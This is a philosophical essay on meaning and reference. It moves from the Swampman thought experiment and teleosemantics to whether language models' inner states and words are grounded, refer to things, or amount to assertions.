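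Much of Davidson's other work seems to support the view that Swampman means what he says. To explain what meaning is, Davidson imagined a "radical interpreter", who starts out knowing neither what a speaker's words mean nor, in any detail, what the speaker believes. She notes which sentences the speaker accepts in which circumstances, assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and reasonably consistent, and works out a theory of what the sentences mean. Davidson thought that an interpreter with enough evidence of this kind could learn everything there is to know about what the speaker means.

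Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig pointed out in 2005 that this interpreter doesn't need to know how a speaker learned the language. As *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* explains their objection, she needs only the speaker's dispositions to respond and the surroundings. Swampman has the same dispositions as Davidson, so she would interpret both in the same way. Davidson could add a rule that a speaker must have a past, but the interpreter's method gives no reason for it, and adding it would mean that her point of view isn't fundamental after all. Lepore and Ludwig would rather drop Swampman. Goldberg (2012), in *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning*, thinks the conflict goes deeper, because the story combines two incompatible accounts of meaning. Both tie what words mean to how a suitable person responds to them, but one can use responses that person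 *could* have, while the other uses responses that person *did* have.

Verheggen denies there was ever a conflict. In 1991 Davidson wrote that a history of causal interactions with the environment partly determines what we think and say, and that he had insisted on something like this for thirty years. She adds that an interpreter has to triangulate with a speaker to find out which features of their surroundings the speaker's words are about, so the speaker must have triangulated with others to have a language.

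The quotation is good evidence of what Davidson believed, but the further argument has a gap. If the interpreter has to triangulate with the speaker, she can do it when they meet, so it doesn't follow that the speaker must have done it with someone else before. At most, it follows that Swampman couldn't mean anything by his words until he met his first interpreter.

### Can later use make up for a missing past?

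The philosopher Henry Jackman tries to keep both Putnam's judgement about Twin Earth and the common judgement that Swampman has thoughts. In a talk, *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, he argues that a speaker's past uses of a word and present dispositions to use it both count towards its meaning, though past uses count for more. An Earthling who knows no chemistry would call the Twin Earth liquid "water" if he saw it. But he has applied the word only to water, and he believes it names a single natural kind, so we take his disposition to be a mistake.

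Dispositions matter more for colour words. Suppose that everything magenta on Earth has one surface texture, and everything magenta on Twin Earth has another. Visitors from Earth who call things there "magenta" aren't making a mistake, even though they had only ever used the word for things with the first texture. Their past use didn't settle whether the word covered both textures, but their dispositions do.

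Swampman has no past uses of words to outweigh his dispositions. Jackman thinks it is a mistake to treat having no history with "water" as a history of using the word for nothing. Interpreters often look at what people say later to work out what they mean now, and Swampman will go on to use "water" for water, so Jackman concludes that he means water by it from the start. Jackman's wider view is temporal externalism, named in the title of his dissertation, *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* (1996).

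How someone later uses a word is good evidence of what they meant by it, but it is harder to accept that later use helps determine what they meant. Suppose a second bolt of lightning killed Swampman as he said "There's some water". He would never use the word again, but it would be strange if he meant less by the sentence than a Swampman who survived. One could reply that it is enough that he *would* have gone on to use the word for water. But then his dispositions determine what he meant, and his actual later use isn't needed.

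Jackman quotes Jerry Fodor, who held roughly that view. For Fodor, Swampman's "water" means water because water is what would cause him to say it in situations close to his own. But this implies that Davidson and his double on Twin Earth mean the same thing by "water", which Putnam's story was supposed to rule out. Jackman avoids this by giving past use priority where there is any. That part of his proposal is plausible and doesn't depend on his appeal to the future. A speaker's history can help determine which thing a word refers to, even if the word could mean something without that history.

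### What Swampman lacks

Some of what Davidson says about Swampman is plainly right. In *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, Leclerc (2005) uses the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's idea of a "rooted" property, which a thing can have at one time only if it also exists at another. Being divorced, remembering one's father and recognising a friend are all rooted in the past, so Swampman can have none of these properties on his first day, however vivid his impressions.

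Leclerc adds knowing the meaning of a word to the list, arguing that in one important sense, to know something is to have learned it and not forgotten it. Swampman knows no words in that sense. But he could still use English, and the dispute is about whether using it well is enough to mean something.

Proper names are a middle case. Jackman imagines another duplicate of Davidson, who appears 20,000 years ago on an empty planet. He can't be thinking of Memphis, though perhaps "Memphis" is an empty name for him, as "Prometheus" was for people who believed in Prometheus. But he might well have thoughts about toasters, because what makes something a toaster is mainly what it is for, and he is disposed to apply the word by that standard. Even the Swampman on Earth may have trouble with names at first, since he would think his use of "Putnam" derives from Putnam, and it doesn't.

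Intentions are the most important of the disputed items, because Grice's analysis of speaker meaning depends on them. Leclerc asks how Swampman could form an intention to use words whose meanings he never learned. He argues that to use a word in a new situation, a speaker has to judge that the situation is similar to earlier ones, and Swampman knows of none. Wittgenstein's account of picking a red flower suggests a reply. People sent to fetch one usually just look about, walk up to a flower and pick it, without comparing it to anything. If they don't consult the past, Swampman's lack of one doesn't put him at a disadvantage.

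It is also hard to describe what is wrong with Swampman. *What really lives in the swamp* sets out the argument that he would obviously see and make plans, and would wonder how he had got from a seminar room to a swamp. The natural description, that he misremembers the seminar, already grants him a state with content, because a false memory is *about* something and represents it wrongly. Davidson therefore has to say that Swampman isn't even mistaken. He must also explain why Swampman lifts the kettle with a cloth without saying, as we would of anyone else, that he believes it is hot and doesn't want to be burned.

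These considerations make it more likely than not that Swampman has some general thoughts and intentions from the start. But the considerations rest largely on intuitions about a very strange case, and Davidson said his own view did not depend on science fiction.

### How long would he have to wait?

Davidson did not think Swampman's condition was permanent. In a footnote he says that an accidentally or artificially created object could think, and that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history. He doesn't say how much time. Verheggen requires a "significant history" of using words with other people. Jackman thinks Davidson had a few months in mind.

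Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that Swampman could begin to have states that are about things within a single action. Suppose a fly was bothering the original man when Swampman appeared, so Swampman starts to wave his hand too. He soon stops if there is no fly near him, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes, mutters about it and keeps waving. By then, Lalor says, the states that guide his hand are about the fly, because feedback from the fly is helping to sustain them. He compares Swampman to someone who rides a bicycle properly at the first attempt and is still riding a bicycle. Some defenders of teleosemantics, on which an inner state's content depends on its function, reply that without an evolutionary past Swampman couldn't begin to learn.

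Lalor holds that Swampman would acquire content gradually. Swampman might get thoughts about a politician on hearing the man's name, and thoughts about beech trees after asking a passer-by where to find one. Some words may also depend on a community. Lalor imagines Swampman in a city where two cultures draw the boundaries between colours differently. Swampman uses "red" as one culture does and "green" as the other does, and is unsure about "blue". Until he belongs to one of the two cultures, there may be no fact about whether he uses such words correctly.

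*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* suggests that the wait might be very long. Swampman's brain would register Davidson's position in the swamp while his eyes showed him another, so he might be mad from the start and never recover. But this problem comes mostly from the swamp setting, and could be avoided if lightning instead copied a man asleep in a dark room into an identical dark room.

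Suppose Swampman needs only minutes to start meaning what he says. He comes in and says "The kettle is hot" but means nothing by it. After chatting about the kettle with Davidson's friends, he says it again and means it, though his abilities have hardly changed. Davidson could reply that a man can become a grandfather while asleep, without any change in himself. But becoming a grandfather doesn't alter the explanation of why he lifts a kettle with a cloth, whereas acquiring beliefs and intentions is supposed to.

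Even if we accept the sudden change, it gives little support to an acquisition requirement. Swampman didn't learn English during the chat, because he could already use it as well as Davidson. He only gained some contact with kettles and with people who talk about them. If such brief contact is enough, then the requirement is for contact, which can come before or after a speaker masters the language. A speaker doesn't need anything like a childhood, and one whose training lacked the right kind of contact could still come to mean things later.

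If Swampman needs months or years of history before he can mean what he says, history matters much more than if a short time were enough. The extra time would then need an explanation. A child needs it to learn the language, and Swampman has nothing to learn. Verheggen's "significant history" could be the time two people need to settle what their words apply to, but Swampman and Davidson's friends would agree from the first afternoon about whether nearly any object is a table.

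## Can selection or training give inner states their content?

Davidson said that Swampman needs a past, but he didn't explain what a past would do for him. According to teleosemantics, a past matters because a state's content depends on what the state is *for*, which usually depends on why creatures came to have it. This is a constitutive claim, since it makes history part of what content consists in. But the history needn't include conversation, joint attention or anything else from a human childhood. Natural selection is enough, and training might be too.

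### The frog's mistake

When a fly passes, a frog's brain goes into a certain state and its tongue shoots out. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, calls the state F and sets out the standard account of why F is about flies. Among the ancestors of today's frogs, F tended to occur when a fly was near. The tongue then caught the fly often enough for those frogs to eat well and leave more offspring, which inherited the mechanism. So frogs have F today because it carried information about flies. Carrying that information is F's function, and F therefore represents a fly.

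Now somebody flicks a lead pellet past the frog. F occurs, and the frog swallows the pellet. The frog seems to have made a mistake, but it is hard to explain what the mistake was. If F meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or pellet", since pellets cause it too, and the frog would have been right. Jacob describes in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* how this problem affected an early theory by the American philosopher Fred Dretske. In 1981 Dretske proposed that a signal carries information about something only if a law ensures that the signal never occurs without it, which means that the signal can't be wrong.

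Functions help because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Joe's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too damaged to secrete any. Nobody could discover this function just by watching what the gland does now. Most defenders of teleosemantics therefore define a part's function by its history, roughly as whatever earlier parts of that kind did that explains why such parts still exist.

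The explanation has to be the right sort, though. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him letting go. The current flows because he is holding on, and he is holding on because it flows, but his grip isn't *for* conducting electricity. Larry Wright conceded that his early definition of this kind gave the wrong answer here. Later definitions usually require selection, and some require it to be recent, so that an emu's wings no longer count as being for flying.

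Natural selection can't have produced states for representing kettles, or the iPads that *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) mentions, because these things haven't existed long enough, so learning has to supply some functions too. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Nicholas Shea recognises three sources of functions, which are natural selection, learning from feedback, and whatever helps a single organism to persist. On Shea's account, behaviour succeeds if it has the kind of outcome that helped to create or reinforce the tendency to behave that way.

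### Dretske's indicators and Millikan's consumers

Dretske later kept the idea of information and added functions that come from learning. Suppose a state in a rat's brain indicates that a light is on but at first doesn't affect what the rat does. An experimenter then sets up a bar that delivers food only while the light is on. As the rat learns, the state comes to make the rat press the bar, and the state gets this role *because* it indicates that the light is on. Learning thereby gives the state the function of indicating that the light is on. If a knock on the head later produces the state in the dark, the state misrepresents the light as being on.

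Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, objects that carrying information can't be a function. As Jacob explains, she thinks a thing's function is one of its effects, whereas whether it carries information depends on its causes. She looks instead at whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. In the rat, the consumer is whatever controls the pressing, and pressing helps the rat only when it brings food. So on her account the state's content is closer to "food available" than to "light on".

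The state doesn't have to be right very often, either. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, mentions very cautious warning signals, which animals may give when there is no danger. Such a signal can still be about danger if the few true alarms save enough lives. Millikan also accepts kinds of history besides Dretske's conditioning, including evolution and the selection of ideas that people copy from one another.

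The frog's flies are food, and they are also small, dark, moving things. Catching them helped the frog's ancestors under each of these descriptions, so it is unclear which one F represents. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls this indeterminacy one of the most prominent objections to theories that explain content in natural terms. Millikan's appeal to consumers narrows the choice, because a dark speck that isn't food is no use to a frog's stomach, but it doesn't obviously decide between "fly" and "food". This may matter little for frogs, but it matters more for a language model, whose states might represent a city or only how people write about it.

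### Replacing Swampman's heart, and his beliefs

Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on these theories his inner states have no functions and no content. Lalor explains why with a similar case, in which a man has a heart attack and an exact duplicate of him appears at that moment. The man's heart is malfunctioning, because hearts exist today thanks to earlier hearts that pumped blood, and his has stopped doing so. The duplicate's heart has no such history, so it isn't supposed to do anything and nothing is wrong with it. Likewise, Swampman's visual system isn't supposed to detect anything, so it can't get anything right or wrong. If content requires a difference between right and wrong, his inner states have no content.

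Millikan and Karen Neander accept this conclusion, and Neander allows Swampman only "replica-beliefs" and "replica-desires". Both are among those who think Swampman couldn't even begin to learn, since learning builds on basic perceptual states that get their functions from evolution. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea agrees that Swampman has no settled content, but only at first.

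Many people find it obvious that Swampman has beliefs. Millikan and David Papineau reply that they are trying to discover what beliefs are, not to analyse the everyday concept of belief, and that intuitions about an imaginary case are poor evidence about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the case of water, which people could recognise without being experts on its nature.

This is a fair reply to an intuition with no argument behind it. However, we accept that water is H₂O partly because being H₂O explains what water does, and Swampman's replica-beliefs explain why he picks up the kettle with a cloth just as well as Davidson's beliefs explained why Davidson did. The theory's defenders can say that history also explains why the cloth works. Davidson used one because cloths had protected him before, while it is a fluke that Swampman's habits suit hot kettles. But that only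 explains how Swampman came to have such useful habits, and doesn't show that he lacks beliefs.

### Functions without a past

The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function as what it currently contributes to something the whole system can do. Swampman's heart then has the function of pumping blood, because pumping keeps his blood circulating. But *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* points out that a part that stops making its contribution isn't malfunctioning on this definition. It merely has a different causal role, so we again can't say that the frog made a mistake.

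One could add that a part malfunctions when it stops helping the whole to stay alive. That seems right for Swampman, whose clotted artery will kill him whatever his past. This test is less useful for a language model, which doesn't have to stay alive.

The abstract proposes "deployment functions" for AI systems instead. A system has the function of answering factual questions if people design, deploy or use it to answer them, whatever it learned to do in training. An inner part gets a function by contributing to that, even if nobody knows the part exists. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but the minerals still helped the concrete do what they made it for. Since people want correct answers, an inner part that gives wrong information is malfunctioning, so the definition allows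 for mistakes. It also suits researchers who study a model's insides, because they usually want to know why the model fails at what people use it for today.

Deployment functions may well explain what those researchers mean by "represents". But they depend on the intentions of designers and users, which already have content, so they can't explain where content comes from. They also make a model's inner states a bit like the marks on a map, which are about Paris because people use them to stand for Paris. They leave open whether any state in the model would be about Paris without such people, which is what matters for whether the model has thoughts of its own.

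### Communication without Gricean intentions

Millikan's theory also covers signals between individuals. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter on theories of this kind, applies it to monkeys that run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The first call is about leopards because running up a tree is the right response to a leopard. Likewise, the other two are about eagles and snakes. The monkeys that hear the calls are the consumers, and their responses determine what each call means.

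Millikan explains human sentences in much the same way. People keep using the sentence "The kettle is hot" because it has often enough led hearers to believe truly that a kettle was hot, which benefited both speaker and hearer. Millikan treats understanding the sentence as a form of perception, in which the hearer learns about the kettle through the speaker's words much as she might through seeing steam. Neither speaker nor hearer has to think about anyone's intentions. A speaker who couldn't form communicative intentions could therefore still use language in the way that leads people to keep using it.

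Jacob accepts much of this as an account of why people communicate but thinks a separate account is needed of *how* they do it. A biologist can explain what birds gain from singing without knowing, or learning much about, what happens in their brains. For people, Jacob prefers an account in Grice's tradition, in which the hearer works out what the speaker is trying to convey. He also separates understanding from acceptance, since a hearer can understand that her brother is telling her the kettle is cold without believing him. People need this ability because a speaker may gain from being believed even when he isn't telling the truth. If understanding were like seeing steam, it would be harder to explain how she could fully understand what her brother said and still reject it.

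Millikan could reply that people sometimes distrust their eyes as well. The host who says that the kettle is hot, meaning that tea is on its way, is a harder case. People have used that sentence to talk about kettles, so the guest has to work out the message about tea in some other way, and an obvious one is to think about what the host intends. Millikan's theory may therefore explain much of linguistic meaning but leave out some speaker meaning.

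### Five kinds of grounding

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies teleosemantics to language models. A model turns words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes more vectors from them. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how these vectors could be about dogs or cities without a person to interpret them. This is a version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which he illustrated with someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese.

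They find five things that people call "grounding":

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing in the world that it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word with perceptions or movements, such as the look of a football or the feel of kicking one.
- Relational grounding connects words with other words, as "bachelor" is connected with "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what two people do when they make sure they have understood each other.
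- Epistemic grounding connects words with a store of information, such as a medical database.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Linking the word "dog" to a picture of a dog, for example, connects one representation with another but doesn't explain how the picture comes to be about dogs. Two people who agree on what "dog" refers to must already have ways of referring to dogs. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them on this point but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

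They hold that a state is referentially grounded only if it carries information about something in the world and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information. They think language models easily meet the first condition, because people who have seen dogs write about dogs, and models train on that writing. This link is indirect, but most people are also linked only indirectly to some things they can talk about, such as enriched uranium.

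The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text. Their main argument is that post-training adds other standards. If raters always prefer the more accurate answer, inner states survive because they help the model get facts right, and whether it does so depends on the world.

Grindrod objects that post-training is a marginal procedure and isn't what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their inner states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière rightly answer that content has little to do with being impressive, since quite simple animals have states with content. The premise that post-training is marginal has also become less plausible. In a more recent post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that fine-tuning, which is part of post-training, has become increasingly central to what models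 can do.

They argue more tentatively that pretraining alone might sometimes be enough. There are far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, seems to do this. Researchers found states in it that encode which squares are "mine", "yours" or empty. When they altered one of these states so that a piece changed sides, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. But most text isn't about something as limited as a game with fixed rules and a small board.

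On this view, cameras and bodies matter less than one might expect. A model trained only to match photographs with captions has no standard of success beyond the matching. Attaching a robot arm to an already trained language model gives the model's states new content only if the model is then trained on what the arm achieves.

### A state that tracks where a city is

Suppose a language model has an inner state that varies with how far north a city is and affects what the model writes about the city. During pretraining, the model is given the words "We left Rome and drove north to". The state makes "Florence" more probable than "Naples". The next word is "Florence", so the adjustments that follow tend to preserve the state. The state helps the model predict the word because Florence is north of Rome, and people who drive there from Rome write that they drove north.

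We could say that training selected the state for tracking where cities are, or for tracking what people write about where they are. The two nearly always agree, so we need cases where they differ to tell these descriptions apart. For example, many people think that New York is further north than Rome, but Rome is about one degree further north. If most texts that compare the two cities repeat the mistake, pretraining rewards a state that leads the model to repeat it too, and penalizes one that leads the model to write "Rome".

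This looks like good evidence that pretraining selects for tracking what people write. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's point about efficiency suggests a reply. A single map of the world would help with millions of sentences, so a model might keep an accurate map and store the popular mistake separately. The map would then have survived because it matched the world, and the model would have learned the mistake as a fact about writers. Researchers would have to look inside a particular model to find out whether it works like this, as they did with Othello-GPT.

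In post-training, a rater might ask a model whether Rome or New York is further north and check the answer in an atlas. If the model says "New York", training makes that answer less likely and changes whatever produced it. If it says "Rome", training preserves the state that helped produce the answer, because that state got Rome's position right. But a rater who relies on memory may prefer "New York", and then training selects for agreeing with raters. So the world has to affect which answers the developers reward, and wanting accurate answers isn't enough. A model that plans deliveries and is rewarded only when the van arrives is closer to the frog, because its reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of where the city is.

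Post-training may not include any questions about Florence. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their argument covers only areas where post-training emphasised accuracy. They also suggest in their later post that a model's states may represent things people have no concepts for. The state we took to be about latitude might instead track some mixture of latitude, climate and how tourists talk, if training rewarded tracking that mixture.

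None of this gives the model a communicative intention. The frog has a state about flies, but it isn't trying to communicate anything about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't trying to show that language models understand anything or perform linguistic acts.

### Assertion

Asserting something takes more than an inner state with content. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have descriptive functions, meaning roughly that their purpose is to say how things are, and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) explains that, on their view, the outputs of a model that has only been pretrained may have no function beyond being statistically probable, but suitable fine-tuning can give them the function of being true or informative. A model without fine-tuning therefore fails the first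 requirement, while one fine-tuned for correctness may meet it.

Butlin and Viebahn think that even the second model fails the other requirement, because assertion is a social practice with norms and nobody can hold the model to them. Training does penalise a model for false answers, but the penalties come from its developers, usually before the model talks to the public. Someone who misses a train because of a chatbot's answer can complain to it or stop using it, but it is hard to see how either would sanction the chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn also point out that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their own behalf, and can then be held responsible for them.

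Training matters to one half of this account, and the other half is about the speaker's present standing among other people. But someone can mean something without asserting anything, as a girl does when she holds out an empty cup to her father.

### Copied weights and lucky weights

Companies copy a trained model's parameters, also called its weights, and run many copies at once. On a teleosemantic view, a copy isn't in Swampman's position, even though it has never been through training itself, because a function comes from whatever explains why things of that kind continue to exist. Today's frogs didn't take part in the selection that gave F its function, but they inherited F from frogs that did. Similarly, the copy has its states because the original's training produced them, so if the original's state is about Florence, the copy's is too.

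This is a sensible result. Teleosemantics requires only that the history be somewhere in the speaker's line of descent. Requiring each speaker to have learned its language would exclude the copy.

Coelho Mollo and Millière then imagine a model whose random starting weights happen to be exactly those of a fully trained model. They hold that this "Swamp LLM" has no referential grounding, because nothing selected its states for anything and so nothing counts as its getting an answer right. They add that even brief training would begin to provide some grounding.

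But suppose an engineer overwrites the lucky file with a copy of the trained one. No number changes, and every experiment on the model would give the same results as before, but according to teleosemantics its states have gone from being about nothing to being about cities. Brief training raises the same problem as Swampman's chat about the kettle, since the model could gain content while its abilities hardly changed. Someone who already accepts teleosemantics can accept this result, as Millikan does with Swampman. For anyone else it is a serious drawback, particularly if they wanted content to help explain what the model does.

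In Coelho Mollo and Millière's other case, a model has only pretraining but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that has also had post-training. They say that it has whatever content pretraining can provide, but lacks the content that the other model owes to post-training. Suppose someone asks both models whether Rome or New York is further north, and both answer "Rome". If pretraining selected only for tracking what people write, the model with post-training has answered correctly, while the model without it has made a mistake about what people usually write. Yet a traveller who wanted to know which city is further north would have no reason to prefer either model's answer.

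## Do words bring their meaning with them from a community?

Defenders of teleosemantics think the history that matters is that of the speaker's inner states. Other philosophers think it can be the history of the words instead. People called Florence "Florence" long before anyone trained a language model, and a speaker who picks up the name may also pick up its reference, without keeping track of where the city is. If so, the speaker only has to get the word from people who already use it, and reading it in a text might be enough.

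### Kripke's chain

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave this idea its best-known form in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). He pointed out that people often use a name without knowing a description that fits only the person named. Someone might hear about Richard Feynman in the marketplace and remember only that he is a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann. If that person then asks where Feynman lives, the question is still about Feynman. This counts against an older view, on which a name refers to whoever fits the description its user associates with it.

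Kripke explained this by a chain of communication. Feynman's parents name their baby and talk about him to friends, other people meet him or hear of him, and the name passes from person to person until it reaches the man in the market. The man refers to the person named at the start of the chain, even if he has forgotten who told him about Feynman. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, divides the account into two parts. Somebody first fixes what the name refers to, either with the person present or by giving a description, and others then pass the name on.

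Kripke thought that to join the chain, a new user must hear the name and also intend, on learning it, to use it with the same reference as the person it came from. His example is someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark. He got the name from people who use it for the emperor, but he now uses it to refer to the aardvark.

Kripke's account therefore requires both a history and an intention. Language models have something like the history, since they learn from text that people wrote. Much of the dispute about their words is over whether they also need the intention.

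### Putnam's ant and his machine

Hilary Putnam agreed that what a speaker refers to depends partly on history, but he thought a machine could use all the right words and refer to nothing. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he describes the ant that Grindrod later borrowed, but here it happens to trace a caricature of Winston Churchill rather than a sentence. Putnam denies that the ant has drawn a picture of Churchill, even if the likeness is good.

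He then considers a "Turing test for reference". The mathematician Alan Turing had suggested judging whether a machine thinks by seeing whether people who exchange written messages with it can tell it from a person. Putnam's version tests whether the machine's words refer to anything. He imagines a machine that would pass but has no eyes, ears or hands. It can discuss apples but couldn't recognise one. People go from seeing an apple to saying "There's an apple", and from saying "I'll buy some apples" to buying them, while the machine only goes from sentences to other sentences. Putnam concludes that the machine doesn't refer to apples, just as the ant didn't draw Churchill.

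The machine is linked to apples through its programmers, who have seen some. Putnam thought this link too weak, because if all apples disappeared, the machine would go on producing the same sentences about them.

The machine is a less clear case than the ant. A language model has a closer link to apples than Putnam's machine did, because it learned from text by millions of people, many of whom had eaten apples. If apples had been blue, those people would have written that they were, and the model would have learned to write it too. A speaker also may not need to know whether a thing still exists in order to refer to it. A hermit who hadn't heard that apples had died out would still be referring to them when he talked about apples years later. Putnam could reply that the hermit can at least recognise an apple, but Kripke's man in the market shows that this can't be a requirement for every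 word.

### Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use a contrast like Putnam's to argue that language models' words may refer to things. At a picnic, ants form a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. He had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he read a one-sentence article that wrongly credited Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof. Luke's message is still a false claim about Peano, whereas the ants' pattern isn't about anyone.

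Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has never met him, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has only one substantive belief about him, which is false.
2. So what separates Luke from the ants isn't knowledge or experience of Peano. It is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
3. A language model trained on the same article gets the name from the same community.
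4. So if the model belongs to that community too, its "Peano" refers to Peano.

The same goes for some words that aren't names. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has made a mistake about the tree. Her word "beech" refers to beeches partly because she defers to people who know about trees, using the word for whatever they use it for.

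If this is right, Bender and Koller were wrong to treat a model's training text as mere form, because the text's history connects its words to things whether or not the model can find out what those things are. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a word can't refer to a thing unless its user has some experience of that thing. But it doesn't show that a model could *learn* what "Peano" refers to, which was Bender and Koller's topic.

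Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that a language model belongs to the community. Membership might require certain intentions. They reject the demanding requirement that Luke intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, because then he would be referring to Gödel. A less demanding requirement is an implicit intention to use the name as others do, which one might credit to a small child. They leave open whether language models can have even that intention.

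Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves, and he eventually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the one about Peano. Most people would say that Izzy has joined our community and can refer to Peano. He has even less contact with the world than the Hungarian reader, who at least had kettles, so he is a good counterexample to the view that every speaker needs to have perceived something. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so it is easy to suppose that he also intends to use words as his correspondents do. We therefore can't infer from his case whether a system with no intentions could refer to Peano.

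### Can a model's design replace the intention?

Koch assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions. He takes the purpose of Kripke's condition to be keeping later uses of a name in line with earlier ones and excluding cases like the aardvark. Once a speaker has learned a name, she doesn't need to renew the intention each time she uses it, as long as she doesn't form a conflicting one. But something has to ensure continuity when she first learns the name. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that design does it in language models, because their developers build them to go on using words as the training texts do.

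Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words the way people used them in those texts. People learn words by a process that may have little in common with adjusting lists of numbers, and they use words to say that a beach ball in front of them is red, or to apologise. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025), Koch replies that he was describing what developers build models to do, not how the models do it. Koch is right that someone who can't apologise can still use names.

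A bigger problem is that the design doesn't stop a model from using an existing name for something new. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a pet aardvark called Napoleon, it will write one, and "Napoleon" in the story won't refer to the emperor. It may even make up the name itself. Stone and Stojnić describe a case from Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who asked GPT-4 to give a real historical figure a new name and list some facts about him. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, had a part in the Reign of Terror and died by execution. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but GPT-4 had no earlier use of it to continue. Koch can allow this, because he accepts that a model might introduce a name by giving a description. But he then needs to explain why one use of "Napoleon" continues an earlier use and another introduces a new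 name, and he can't appeal to the model's intention.

Wheeler (2025) raises a different objection to Koch in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*. He argues that training doesn't put a model in touch with what writers were referring to, because it treats their texts only as data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in Kant's books, which one could do without caring what Kant meant. The comparison isn't very convincing, since a count of "and" wouldn't help anyone answer a question about Kant, and Wheeler himself thinks that a trained model has implicitly internalised a semantics. He also relies on ChatGPT's account of how it works. ChatGPT's replies to him attribute such accounts to published documents rather than introspection, so the accounts add little to those documents.

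Wheeler thinks the outputs still refer, because of what the designers intended. He imagines a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an e-mail account and a bank. When the bank sends a message to "SAMUEL", it is for one of them in particular, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The general intentions of the programmers and staff, together with the form that this Samuel once filled in, determine which one. Similarly, he argues, the people who built ChatGPT meant it to give true and relevant answers, and they succeeded.

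The form matters more than this suggests, because without it the bank's good intentions wouldn't determine which Samuel the message was for. Similarly, a developer's general wish for true answers doesn't determine whom "Peano" refers to. The only thing the developer has that could do so is the text about Peano. So the designers' intentions probably can't replace Kripke's chain, though they might explain why a model counts as continuing it. In that case, Wheeler's view is closer to Koch's than either of them thinks.

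### Speaking Swahili without knowing it

Green prefers an argument that doesn't involve chains. The British philosopher J. L. Austin called uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar a "phatic act". Green says that he could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks") without knowing what it means, as long as he was sensitive to its grammar, for instance to the first word being a noun and the second a verb. If the dog does bark, he has said something true without knowing what he said. If dust on a worktop happens to settle into the same shapes, they aren't words, because grammar had no influence on where the dust fell. Language models are plainly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual linguistic meaning. This would cover words like "and" and "every", which nobody introduced by pointing at something.

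Koch answers that phatic acts need intentions too. If a fluent speaker's cough sounds just like "go", she hasn't said "go". But Green can easily explain this by saying that grammar had no more influence on the cough than on the dust.

The weakness of Green's argument is that grammar doesn't determine reference. People on Twin Earth speak a language with the same grammar as English, but their "water" refers to something else. To explain why a language model's "water" refers to *our* water, Green has to say where the model got the word, so he needs something like the chain after all.

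### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, think this debate starts from a mistake about human language. They agree that people must be able to judge a model's statements true or false, but they say that chains of use apply to only a narrow class of words. The chain for "Peano" may lead back to Peano, but the chains for "democracy" and "love" seem to lead only to concepts in people's minds. It is also unclear which place "here" could refer to when a language model produces it.

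They also hold that when people use words, the people refer to things and the words don't. People can do this because of what is in their heads. On this view, a word is something like an instruction to the systems a person thinks and plans with. Language models lack those systems, so neither they nor their words refer to anything. Baggio and Murphy suggest that a model's text can still be about electrons, in the sense that it has the subject matter it would have had if a person had written it.

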